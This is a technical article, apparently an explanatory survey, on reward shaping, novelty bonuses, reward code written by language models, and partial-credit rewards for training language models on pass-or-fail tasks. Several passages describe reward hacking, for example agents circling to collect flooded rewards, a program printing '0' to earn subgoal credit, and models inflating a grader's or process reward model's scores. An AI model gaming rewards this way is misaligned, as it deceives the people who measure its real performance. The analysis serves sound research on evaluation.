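Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw the effect in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. Their agents had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through a single opening, either in a wall (SimpleCrossing) or in a line of lava that ends the episode (LavaCrossing). The agents saw only 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells at a time. One of the potentials was minus the length of the shortest walkable path, scaled to −1 at the start. An agent that stays at its starting distance for all 324 steps collects about 3.24 from the last term, while an agent that succeeds in 20 steps collects about 0.1.

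On SimpleCrossing with the 5 × 5 view, three of the ten runs with this potential never learned the task. In those runs, episodes that timed out collected more total reward (2.51 to 2.77) than the few that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14), so ranking episodes by the logged total would place the failures above the successes.

### Logging the potential instead

The potential itself still distinguishes the agents. In the corridor, one failing agent reaches a maximum potential of 3 and the other a maximum of 1, and each is still at its maximum just before the time limit. Researchers can log either the maximum or the last potential as a progress score. In that score, the goal should keep the top value, here 4, because terminal states need zero potential only when calculating the reward.

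Scoring an agent by the highest potential it reaches gives full credit for a single lucky excursion. Scoring it by the last potential avoids this, but the score then depends on where the agent happens to be when time runs out. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) uses the car's speed as the potential in Mountain Car. A car that is doing well still slows down every time it turns around, so its last speed indicates very little. Its highest speed is more useful, and its mechanical energy would probably be better than either.

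A bad potential is a more serious problem in a progress score than in a shaping reward, where its errors cancel over the episode. Those errors remain in a progress score, so a potential that gives higher values to worse states will rank the agents in the wrong order.

### Why the potential affects the speed of learning

Two agents trained with different potentials have the same optimal policies, but one may find them much sooner. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is an agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects this estimate after every step by a fraction of the error

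r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

Wiewiora compares an agent that receives shaping rewards with an agent that does not but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values. Suppose both go through the same experience. For the shaped agent, the error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

For the other agent, every Q-value is larger by the potential of its state, so the error is

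r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action and can be taken outside the maximum. Both agents therefore make the same correction, their tables still differ by exactly Φ(s), and the same argument applies at the next step. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state does not change which action has the highest value or the differences between the values. Agents that choose actions by those differences, as most common methods do, therefore behave identically.

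Shaping therefore changes the agent's first guesses about which states are good, and experience gradually corrects them. It also requires researchers to add Φ(s) back before comparing the value estimates of agents trained with different potentials.

In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions against assuming the equivalence for neural networks or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of their Q-values. The equivalence fails if the potential changes during training, although the optimal policies can stay the same.

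Speed of learning is something researchers can compare fairly, provided they measure it by the task metric. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the area under the success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over the whole of training. They ran 10 seeds in each condition:

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
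| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped a lot on LavaCrossing, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they could not find the opening. The evidence is stronger with the 5 × 5 view (p = 0.007) than with the 7 × 7 view (p = 0.0499). On SimpleCrossing, unshaped agents already did well. The shaped agents' low figure of 0.65 comes largely from the three runs that never learned, and the difference from no shaping could be chance (p = 0.22).

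Early deaths were a misleading guide to final performance in these runs. On LavaCrossing with the 7 × 7 view, the unshaped agents ended 22.5% of their training episodes in lava during the first 500,000 steps, compared with 28.9% for the shortest-path potential and 53.3% for straight-line distance. Lava is a terminal state with zero potential and its neighbours have negative potentials, so stepping into it earns a positive shaping reward. Under straight-line distance, that reward is about 0.5 halfway along the route, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Ranking agents by early deaths would have put the unshaped agents ahead of the shortest-path agents, but the shortest-path agents finished with a success rate of 93%, compared with 76% for the unshaped agents.

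### Choosing and scaling the potential

Ng and colleagues suggest using a potential that approximates each state's value under an optimal policy. If the approximation were perfect, every state would have an optimal value of zero in the shaped task, and in a deterministic task the agent would only have to find the actions whose shaped reward is zero rather than negative. For a grid world with a reward of −1 per step, in which moves succeed 80% of the time, they estimated the value as minus the number of cells to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that estimate.

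Even a perfect potential can fail if it does not suit the agent's initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko used the exact optimal values as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0 and more steadily when they started at 0.01. When they started at 1 or −1, it did not converge within 100,000 steps.

They derive limits on the scale of the potentials by requiring that the agent's first visit to the goal raise its estimate of the action that led there. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, other steps give 0, and Q-values start at 0, then every potential should lie between 0 and 1. The corridor's potentials break this rule. When the agent first reaches the goal, it receives 1 − 3 = −2, so it lowers its estimate of the action that led there. Dividing the potentials by 4 changes that reward to 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Both versions have the same optimal policy,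 but the one with smaller potentials should be easier to learn from.

In long tasks, shaping can also give negative rewards for steps towards the goal. If the corridor continued past state 10 with Φ(s) = s, the step from 10 to 11 would earn 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1, and later steps towards the goal would earn even less. Müller and Kudenko use a potential that grows exponentially, so that the sign of a step's shaping reward depends only on how much progress the step makes. With Φ(s) = 2ˢ, for example, every forward step before the last one earns 0.8 × 2ˢ.

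They also shift the potential by a constant. In Mountain Car, where every step has a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, subtracting 100 from the potential of every non-terminal state adds 1 to the reward of every step except the last. This cancels the constant penalty and gives the agent a clearer signal. Over ten training runs per setting, this shift produced the best policies. Of the other settings they tried, only the unshifted potential also solved the task reliably.

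The same shift caused trouble in a grid world with a reward of −1 per step. The potentials were strongly negative but were set to zero at the time limit, so the agent received a large positive reward for running out of time. In some runs, it kept returning to a state where an earlier episode had timed out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a shift in the opposite direction on SimpleCrossing to penalize waiting, but the agent still never learned in two of ten runs. These results don't seem to provide a general rule for choosing the shift.

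Other researchers get the potential from the agent or another model. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's own value estimates, which helped in some environments and slowed learning in others. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images.

A potential that changes during training keeps the guarantee if the shaping term uses the potential each state had when the agent visited it. Algorithms that replay stored steps can break this condition. Bahrpeyma warns against updating the arrival state's potential while keeping the departure state's old value, because the terms then no longer cancel. Updating both restores the correct form, but the agent's learning target still changes whenever the potential does.

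### Other rewards that are safe in a known environment

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any additive reward that is not potential-based, there is some environment where the bonus makes a worse policy look optimal, so a designer who knows nothing about how actions change the state can't be sure that such a reward preserves the optimal policies.

One such bonus rewards increases in potential without penalizing decreases. It can lead an agent to go in circles, as a simulated bicycle did in a well-known early experiment. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that stepping back and forth between two cells under this bonus earns a discounted total of about 2, comparable to the reward for reaching the goal. In their 20 runs with this bonus, no agent learned the task.

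*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a fixed environment, a new reward preserves the set of optimal policies exactly when it leaves the same actions optimal in every state. Many rewards meet that condition without being potential-based, so a designer who knows the environment has more rewards to choose from.

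In the corridor, subtracting the distance to the goal after every step is one of them. Moving right is still the only optimal action in every state, but the failing agents now get different returns. Waiting forever at state 3 gives about −12.9 and waiting forever at state 1 gives −30, while walking to the goal gives about −4.9. However, the designer has to know that no wall forces a detour.

### A bonus too small to change the order

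A small bonus can break ties without reordering policies that are not tied. Suppose there are finitely many policies, and let g be the smallest difference between any two unequal environment values. Add a bonus wB, where w is a positive weight and B is a measure of progress between 0 and B_max. If policy A is better than policy B₀ on the environment reward, it leads by at least g. The bonus can reduce that lead by at most wB_max, so A stays ahead whenever

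w < g / B_max

Policies with equal environment values are then ordered by progress. In the corridor, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state either reaches the goal in four steps, for a value of 0.729, or never reaches it, for a value of 0, so the smallest gap between different values is 0.729. If B is the highest state reached, B_max is 4, and any weight w below about 0.18 preserves the ranking of policies with different environment values. With w = 0.1, the agent stuck at state 1 scores 0.1, the one stuck at state 3 scores 0.3, and the successful agent scores 1.129.

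The gap g is hard to find. A 25 × 25 grid with four moves has more than 10³⁷⁵ deterministic policies, and calculating their values would require knowing the environment well enough to solve the task without training. The gap can also be tiny. If policies in the corridor can depend on the time step and episodes last up to 50 steps, some policies reach the goal at step 49 and others at step 50. Their values differ by only about 0.0006, so the weight would have to stay below about 0.00016.

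If policies may choose actions at random, as most agents do during training, there is no smallest gap between their values, because one agent can always succeed slightly more often than another. Suppose two agents reach the goal in four steps in 0.1% and 0.3% of episodes and never reach it otherwise. Their values differ by about 0.0015, and a bonus with w = 0.1 could easily reverse their order. A weight small enough to prevent this would make the bonus almost useless for learning.

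Some methods start with a larger bonus and reduce it during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, a method by Behboudian and colleagues in which the bonus fades until the agent trains on the environment reward alone. By the end of training, the optimal policies are the same as they would be without the bonus. The bonus can still distort an early comparison, and returns from different stages of training are not on the same scale.

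A researcher who only wants to rank agents can sort them by the task metric and break exact ties by highest potential. This gives the same order as adding a sufficiently small bonus, without having to choose a weight for the bonus or change the training reward. With few evaluation episodes, though, one lucky success still puts an agent ahead of every agent that had no successes.

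## Signals that are learned from data or written by a model

A designer who cannot say which steps lead to success can still get a graded signal by calculating it from an agent's experience or by using a language or vision model. Researchers developed most of these signals to help a single agent learn, and many of the signals change as that agent learns. Two agents can then get different rewards for the same behaviour, so comparing their totals is not fair.

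### Averages of past returns

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, replace the environment reward with an average over past episodes. The input is the agent's own record of states, actions and returns. The output is a "guidance reward" for each pair of state and action:

r_g(s, a) = average return of the past episodes in which the agent took action a in state s

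Their worked example has two decisions, with these four episodes:

| First action | Second action | Return |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₃ | 1 |
| a₁ | a₄ | 3 |
| a₂ | a₃ | 1 |
| a₂ | a₄ | 1 |

The guidance reward is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for a₁ and 1 for a₂. For the second decision, it is 1 for a₃ and 2 for a₄. The agent now gets a useful reward for each action instead of a single number at the end.

The scale of the guidance rewards depends on the agent's history. If the agent follows the best path in 70% of episodes and each of the others in 10%, the guidance rewards for a₁ and a₄ rise from 2 to 2.75, although the task is the same. The algorithm also rescales returns so that the agent's worst episode so far counts as 0 and its best as 1, which means logged guidance rewards can fall as the agent improves. With returns from 1 to 3, an average of 2 becomes 0.5. If the agent later has an episode with a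 return of 9, an action whose average is still 2 drops to 0.125.

Guidance rewards contain no information before the first success. Every failed episode in Mountain Car returns −200, so every action the agent has tried has an average of −200, and the rescaling formula divides zero by zero. Gangwani and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a useful reward at the end of every episode. In their 50 × 50 grid world, that reward was minus the final distance to the goal, so failed episodes already had different returns. Their method helps when the reward is delayed. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they withheld all reward until the end of the episode, and a standard algorithm scored 235 without guidance rewards and 2,981 with them.

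The first success doesn't help much to compare agents either. Suppose 999 episodes return 0 and the next returns 1. An action the agent took in all 1,000 episodes gets a guidance reward of 0.001, which is the agent's success rate so far. An action it took only in the successful episode gets 1, even if that action was useless.

Other methods that learn a reward from the environment reward have the same problem. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, point out that two earlier methods, LIRPG and SORS, may be unable to update their reward functions until the agent receives a non-zero reward. Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, train a second agent to choose rewards for the first. Its rewards are random at first, which Ma, Sima and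 colleagues expect to widen exploration, and become informative only after it has learned. Ranking agents by these rewards early in training would therefore be partly random.

Another kind of smoothing works across neighbouring states and can do harm if it starts too soon. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and its rewards. The smoothing step takes a state with a high predicted reward, finds a nearby state where the prediction is very different, and trains the model to bring the two predictions closer.

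On Catch Point, where the agent has to approach a target and catch it, the final return was 8.49 when smoothing began after training had settled, 8.12 without smoothing, and −10.29 when smoothing began at the start. Early smoothing gave the worst result on all six benchmarks, which the paper attributes to early reward estimates being too inaccurate to smooth. The benefit of late smoothing is much less certain, because the gain was only 0.37 and the standard deviation between runs was more than 2. These results are for a learned reward model and may not carry over to guidance rewards, although those also spread credit from very few episodes at first.

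### Novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so it works before any success. The input is the agent's current state and a record of where it has been, and the output is a number that shrinks as the state becomes familiar. Devidze and colleagues use a bonus based on counting visits:

B(s) = λ / √N(s), where N(s) = (λ/B_max)² + number of visits so far

Here λ sets the size of the bonus and B_max is its highest possible value. With both set to 1, the calculation goes as follows:

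1. Before the first visit to a state, N is 1, so the agent gets a bonus of 1 for reaching it.
2. Each visit adds 1 to N.
3. After 3 visits, the bonus is 1/√4 = 0.5. After 99 visits, it is 0.1.

In large environments, similar states share a count.

Suppose a maze has an exit four cells from the start and a dead end four cells away in the other direction, and episodes last at most four steps. One agent always walks to the exit and another always walks into the dead end. Each collects a total bonus of 4 in its first episode, 2 in its fourth and 0.4 in its hundredth. Their bonus curves are identical, so a falling bonus may mean that the agent has mastered the task or that it is stuck.

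A bonus that stays high is just as ambiguous, because the agent may be finding new parts of the environment or watching something unpredictable (the "noisy TV" problem). Devidze and colleagues warn that random outputs can keep such an agent watching forever.

Two agents' bonuses are also on different scales, because each agent has its own visit counts. An agent that enters the last room of a maze for the first time gets a bonus of 1, while one that has already been there 99 times gets 0.1. Ranking them by bonus would put the less experienced agent first. By the end of training, the bonus should carry very little information about any agent. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent has learned how its surroundings behave, since a lasting bonus may bias the policy.

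Exact counts are of little use when states are images, because the same image rarely appears twice. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses a prediction error instead. One neural network has fixed random weights and turns each state into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers for the states the agent visits, and its error is the bonus. States the agent has seen often should have lower errors (*HAC Explore*, 2021). With this bonus, known as RND, an agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, the game on which DQN never scored.

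RND has the same problem of scale, and it is often worse. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) describes a version that normalises each bonus by the running mean and standard deviation of earlier ones, so the result depends on the agent's history through both the trained predictor and the normalisation. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies RND to language models learning mathematics. Its prediction network takes the language model's internal activity as input, so the input also changes during training.

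The size of the bonus can matter more than the algorithm. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried three weights for the RND bonus on DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On the 5 × 5 version, the success rate was 100% with a weight of 0.01, 14.8% with 0.1 and 4.5% with 0.5. Agents without a bonus reached 99.8%. On the 8 × 8 version, no weight gave a success rate above 1%.

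Episodic novelty measures can have a common scale across agents. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes episodic bonuses, which start afresh in each episode, from those based on an agent's whole experience. A simple episodic measure is the number of different cells an agent visits in one episode, which means the same thing for every agent. But it measures how widely the agent roams, so an agent that has learned the shortest route may score lower than one that wanders.

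### Reward code written by language models

A language model can also write the reward function. Given a description of the task and of the variables that the code can read, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying, the model writes a short program that calculates a reward at every step. All agents that train on this program are rewarded on the same scale.

The best-known early system is Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented in 2024. It used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots and ran an evolutionary search over hundreds of candidates. Text2Reward, from the same year, generated reward code from a task description and a compact representation of the environment.

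*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines what goes wrong with such code on sparse tasks. For most of the experiments, the language model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Each of ten training runs per task used a separately generated reward function. In one condition, the model wrote the function once. In another, it revised the function up to three times after trial runs of 500 episodes. These are some of the success rates over the last 100 training episodes:

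| Task | No added reward | Written once | Revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Generated rewards helped most on tasks with clear intermediate steps, such as picking up a key. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better with no added reward. The DoorKey average was 58.3%, but the standard deviation was 47.3 points, close to the maximum possible, so most functions must have either nearly solved the task or failed almost completely.

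Wang, Tang and colleagues identify three types of failure:

- **Reward flooding.** The function pays small rewards so often that they outweigh success. One function for DoorKey paid 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. At that rate, 100 forward steps earn 2 points, while MiniGrid pays at most 1 for reaching the goal.
- **Misunderstanding the environment.** The code gives an action the wrong number, for example, or reads a variable that does not exist.
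- **Weak shaping.** The added rewards are too small to guide the agent. This was rarer and harder to tell apart from ordinary failure to learn.

Flooding is the most dangerous of these for a comparison, because the agent that walks in circles has an excellent learning curve. The study's automatic check flags an average shaped reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%. The check is useful but unreliable. On KeyCorridor, removing it raised the success rate from 71% to 100% in a small test with three seeds, which suggests that false alarms had led the model to make good functions worse. The check also gave a warning every time on simulated running tasks, which have no success criterion.

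The researchers trained agents on DoorKey 8 × 8 with every combination of five functions and five seeds. The choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (95% interval: 66% to 100%). If a researcher trained two algorithms on separately generated functions, any difference in their success would probably reflect the functions. Training both algorithms on the same function avoids this problem. Ideally, the researcher would repeat the comparison with several functions, in case one function happens to suit one of the algorithms.

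Better instructions prevent some of the failures. When the prompt described the environment fully and listed common mistakes, all the functions passed a check for invalid actions and undocumented variables. Without revision, these functions gave average success rates on DoorKey 8 × 8 of 79.2% with Haiku 4.5, 91.1% with Claude Opus 5 and 99.5% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Results on KeyCorridor still varied widely between runs, with averages from 52.1% to 84.2%. Revising the functions raised the average in five of the six combinations of model and task, but none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

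None of these functions has the form that guarantees the optimal policies stay the same, so a high return under generated reward code still needs to be checked against the task metric.

### Progress judged from images

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input, so it can estimate progress without access to the environment's variables. The method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* gives such a model pairs of images from the agent's training and a short description of the goal. The model labels the image that is closer to the goal. A smaller network then learns a score r for each image, so that

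P(image 1 is closer) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The potential of a non-terminal state is 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r)), which lies between 0 and 0.9 and so stays below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

Two agents' potentials can be on different scales even when they share the same range. Adding 2 to every r leaves all the probabilities in the formula unchanged, but it raises the potential of a state with r = 0 from 0.45 to 0.79. Two networks can therefore give the same probabilities for every pair of images but very different potentials for the same state. The method also retrains the network during each run on images from that run.

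The labels were often poor. The researchers tested two small open models on 100 images from each of seven robot tasks, showing every pair in both orders. Accuracy ranged from 47.7% for opening a drawer to 75.3% for opening a microwave, while always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image 81% to 94% of the time, regardless of which image came second. Anyone using such labels can present each pair in both orders and discard it if the answers conflict.

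On the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance, agents still learned slightly faster than with the sparse reward alone. The researchers suggest that a few good labels or a general incentive to explore may explain this. A signal that speeds up learning may still be useless as a progress score, because errors in the potential do not cancel in such a score.

In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) use the order of video frames instead of a written comparison. They first train a vision-language model on videos of experts. The model receives the frames of a clip with all but the first shuffled, and must rank the shuffled frames from early to late. Its training reward is Spearman's correlation between its ranking and the true order. If it swaps the third and fourth of five frames, the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

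The researchers then freeze this scorer and use it to train an agent. Every 15 steps, the scorer receives the agent's most recent frames, shuffled again, and ranks them by apparent progress. The agent's reward is the correlation between those ranks and the frames' actual order. It is close to 1 if the agent's behaviour looks like steady progress, about 0 if there is no clear direction, and negative if the agent seems to be going backwards. Because the scorer is frozen, every agent gets its rewards on the same scale.

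On level 2 of the Game Boy puzzle game Catrap, agents trained this way succeeded every time, compared with 50% for agents rewarded only for finishing the level. On level 4, the success rates were 72% and 7%. In the platform game Kirby, however, agents rewarded only for success did better, succeeding 40% of the time compared with 7%.

A common scale doesn't help if the scorer is wrong. A well-trained scorer gave 0.77 to a good run in Catrap and −0.04 to one in which the character moved back and forth. An undertrained scorer, which had learned from a different level, gave 0.66 to a run on Catrap's level 3 that ended in a dead end. It gave only 0.15 to a successful run in Kirby, where the moving background was unlike anything in its training. Nobody would rank these two runs against each other, since they come from different games, but each score is badly wrong for its own game.

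Even an accurate scorer measures the direction of progress, not the distance covered, so an agent that moves steadily but slowly can get the same correlation as one that moves fast. The signal also depends on the length of the window. Maksyuta and colleagues tested this on videos they had edited to loop forwards and backwards. With one-second windows, the total reward kept rising even though the robot made no net progress. Windows of three to five seconds largely avoided this, and longer ones gave a signal close to zero. All agents in a comparison therefore need the same window length.

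The evidence that this reward tracks success comes from within training runs. The correlation between an agent's average reward and its success during training was 0.76, 0.87 and 0.42 on Catrap's levels 2, 4 and 6, and 0.13 in Kirby. These correlations show that the reward tends to rise as one agent improves, but not that the better of two agents gets the higher reward.

Success in training is weak evidence about the scorer too. Agents trained with a scorer that had learned from videos of people assembling sofas solved level 2 of Catrap in every run. On level 4, which requires backtracking out of dead ends, agents trained with the same scorer succeeded only 7% of the time.

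### Freeze the signal and use one copy for every agent

Agents can train on any rewards, including rewards that change, as long as the researcher compares them using a separate, fixed signal. The researcher saves episodes from every agent at the same points in training and scores them all with one frozen copy of that signal.

The copy has to include any numbers used for scaling. Suppose agent A's returns have ranged from 0 to 10 and averaged 5, and agent B's have ranged from 0 to 100 and averaged 20. If each agent's returns are rescaled by its own range, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.2. With a common range of 0 to 100, A scores 0.05 and B scores 0.2, which reverses the order.

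For a novelty bonus, the researcher should also save the table of counts or the weights of both networks. The frozen bonus then measures how unfamiliar a state is relative to one fixed set of experience, which is at least the same for every agent. For generated code, the researcher should save the program itself, and for an image-based scorer, the model's weights, the prompt, the window length and the method for cropping and selecting frames.

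Training data can also favour one agent. A scorer that has learned only from agent A's episodes will probably be less accurate in places that only agent B reaches. Training it on recordings from neither agent, or on equal numbers of episodes from both, is safer. If one agent has trained on the scorer's output and the other has not, the first may have learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes, so a second scorer trained on different data is a useful check.

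As with a hand-built signal, the researcher should first test the frozen copy on runs of the same task whose outcomes are known, including some that reach a dead end. If a dead end scores as high as a success, as it might have with the undertrained scorer on level 3, the signal is not ready. Scoring some episodes twice also shows how much the scores vary by chance, which matters for *Rank-Then-Act* because it shuffles the frames randomly.

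If the scorer needs retraining partway through the comparison, the researcher has to rescore all the saved episodes with the new version, including episodes from agents that have already been stopped.

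## Partial credit for language-model agents trained on pass-or-fail tasks

The same problem arises when researchers train language models on tasks with a single grade at the end, such as writing a program that has to pass every test. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual reinforcement learning terms to language models. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of one). The reward is typically zero until the response is complete.

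Researchers give partial credit, such as the share of tests a program passes, to get a graded signal. Partial credit can be either a surrogate reward or a progress score.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

Many researchers train language models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the model learns from differences between its own attempts at the same task:

1. The model attempts the task G times, and each attempt gets a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0.
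2. The algorithm calculates an *advantage* for each attempt, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.
3. It makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and attempts with negative advantages less likely.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the success gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

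With a success rate of p per attempt, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it,

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

For p = 1% and G = 8, the chance that all attempts fail is 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923, and the chance that all succeed is negligible. About 92% of groups therefore teach the model nothing, and in a batch of 64 tasks only about 5 groups carry any signal. Larger groups help, but every extra attempt costs computing time:

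| Success rate | Groups with a signal, 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |

The problem mostly disappears at moderate success rates. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups provide a learning signal when the success rate is between 20% and 80%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) calls an idealization. It also applies to only one task at a time. If a model averages 1% because it always solves one task in 100 and never solves the others, none of its groups provide a signal.

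Real training runs waste many groups because all the attempts in them receive the same reward. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems with a pass-or-fail reward and found that this typically happened in 60% to 70% of groups. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems within 16 attempts.

Attempts in a group can fail in quite different ways. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a real group of eight attempts that all received a reward of zero. Four used up their 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth ran out after one failed call to the code interpreter. The other three used the interpreter until they reached the turn limit, then settled on a flawed algorithm.

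### What partial credit measures, and how a model can inflate it

For code, the obvious form of partial credit is the share of tests passed. Early in training, it separates programs that handle ordinary inputs from programs that crash or print nonsense. But most tests are easy. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on the TACO collection of programming problems. On 53% of the problems, the model already passed over 90% of the tests more than 80% of the time. If a problem has 90 easy tests and 10 hard ones, passing 90 easy tests instead of 80 adds as much credit as passing all the hard tests instead of none.

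A program can also pass most tests with a method that will never pass them all. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the program has to compute products of many numbers. One attempt multiplied everything into a single huge integer and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests before the numbers became too large to handle in time.

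If a reference solution exists, researchers can reward similarity to it. Yang and colleagues mention rewards that compare two programs' syntax trees, which represent each program's structure. Such a score can pick out attempts with a sensible structure even if none of them runs. However, changing a single "<" to "<=" can make a program fail while leaving its tree almost unchanged. A correct program that uses a different algorithm may also score poorly. A model can therefore raise its score by copying the usual layout of a solution.

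Subgoal rewards give partial credit for the stages before a correct answer. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This distinguishes models that are still learning the syntax from models that write working code. But a program that only prints "0" gets at least 0.6 on any problem. A model that always writes this program therefore scores higher than one that solves 30% of problems and crashes on the rest, which averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

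For tasks without tests, another language model can grade each response against a rubric, with items such as whether an essay cites a source and whether it answers the question. The number of items met can distinguish between responses that all still fail. The agent can raise this number by meeting the easy items or by writing text that the grader wrongly marks as meeting the hard ones.

Researchers can also train a *process reward model* to score each step of a solution. In mathematics, it can distinguish a solution that goes wrong in the last line from one that goes wrong in the first. Yang and colleagues describe two ways to get the training labels. People can judge every step, which is expensive, or a program can have a language model finish the solution several times from each step and count how often it succeeds.

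Labels from repeated completions also give little signal when success is rare. If the model succeeds from a correct step only 1% of the time, eight completions will label that step worthless 92% of the time. One study cited by Yang and colleagues found that such labels were often worse than human labels. A model can also learn to exploit the scorer by writing steps it rates highly, or by adding extra steps if the reward is the sum of the scores. When Wang, Liu and colleagues used a learned reward model to score each round of a multi-round programming attempt, training became unstable and collapsed.

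### Partial credit compared with pass-or-fail reward

Li and colleagues compared the two rewards on 403 held-out programming problems. They trained three models for 768 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 64 problems per step. They used GRPO and, for one model, also RLOO, a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In their main experiment (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO), the model rewarded for the share of tests passed was clearly ahead early on, measured by fully correct programs. The lead did not last. The table gives the final percentages of problems solved in one attempt and within 16, with the pass-or-fail result first in each pair:

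| Model | Algorithm | One attempt | Within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6 / 40.9 | 57.6 / 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0 / 40.8 | 58.8 / 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4 / 44.2 | 59.1 / 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9 / 22.8 | 30.5 / 28.8 |

These differences are small. In the main experiment, only the pass-or-fail model solved 15 of the problems, and only the other model solved 8. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 21% of the time. All four comparisons at 16 attempts favour the pass-or-fail reward, but they are not independent because they use the same test problems. The safest conclusion is that the early lead did not predict a better final model. The early lead was also much weaker with RLOO, so it may have depended on how GRPO scales its advantages.

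One explanation is that the share of tests passed often ranks failed attempts in the wrong order. Li and colleagues asked another language model to compare failed attempts with a correct solution and sort them into those that needed a small fix and those that used an unsuitable method. In 116 of the 318 tasks with both kinds (36.5%), the best attempt with an unsuitable method passed more tests than the best fixable one. With other instructions and a second judge, the figure ranged from 28.8% to 37.4%. A progress score based on tests passed would contain the same errors.

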